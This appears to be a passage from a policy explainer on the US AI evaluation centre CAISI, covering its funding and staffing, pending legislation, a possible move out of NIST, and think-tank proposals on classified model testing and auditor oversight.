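Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI wants CAISI to be able to do what UK AISI does. Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, in their documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and mention none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some that the companies did not credit. It also has far less money than UK AISI and less than a third as many staff. Its funding for 2026 is about $15 million, a third of it from a loan.

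Congress has considered several ways to strengthen CAISI. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee advanced in June 2026, would write the centre's current role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the bill, had drafted a broader one with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. That draft would authorise $100 million and have the centre license private auditors. The largest developers would have to employ an auditor but could ignore its recommendations.

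A statute alone would not stop the White House from replacing a director after four days or withholding a report. Congress would also have to protect the director's position or require publication, and Transformer does not report that the bill does either.

The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed sending it to another department, such as Energy, State or War (the Pentagon's new name), because NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose mission is economic growth. A move would reduce the commercial conflict of interest, but the War Department also competes with China and keeps more secrets. A standalone agency with a duty to publish would address both the conflict of interest and the secrecy, though it would need more money and its own experts.

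Other proposals concern the classified process that the June order created. FAS, the scientists' federation that employs Siegel Singh, wants government-funded outside research centres to check the evaluation standards, because nobody with the right expertise could otherwise catch errors. The government has set no criteria for choosing "trusted partners", and FAS wants NIST to publish some. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, fears that closed-door testing invites "abuse and cronyism" and wants Congress to set the rules in public. It asks whether a company that made a false safety claim could still be liable for harm if the government had approved its model.

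IFP, Fist's think tank, puts more weight on capacity. It points out that CISA, which is responsible for defending critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. A centre with enough staff and authority to test Mythos early and share the results inside the government might have helped CISA, while publication rules would not have. Such a centre could test the next Chinese model and share the results in the same way.
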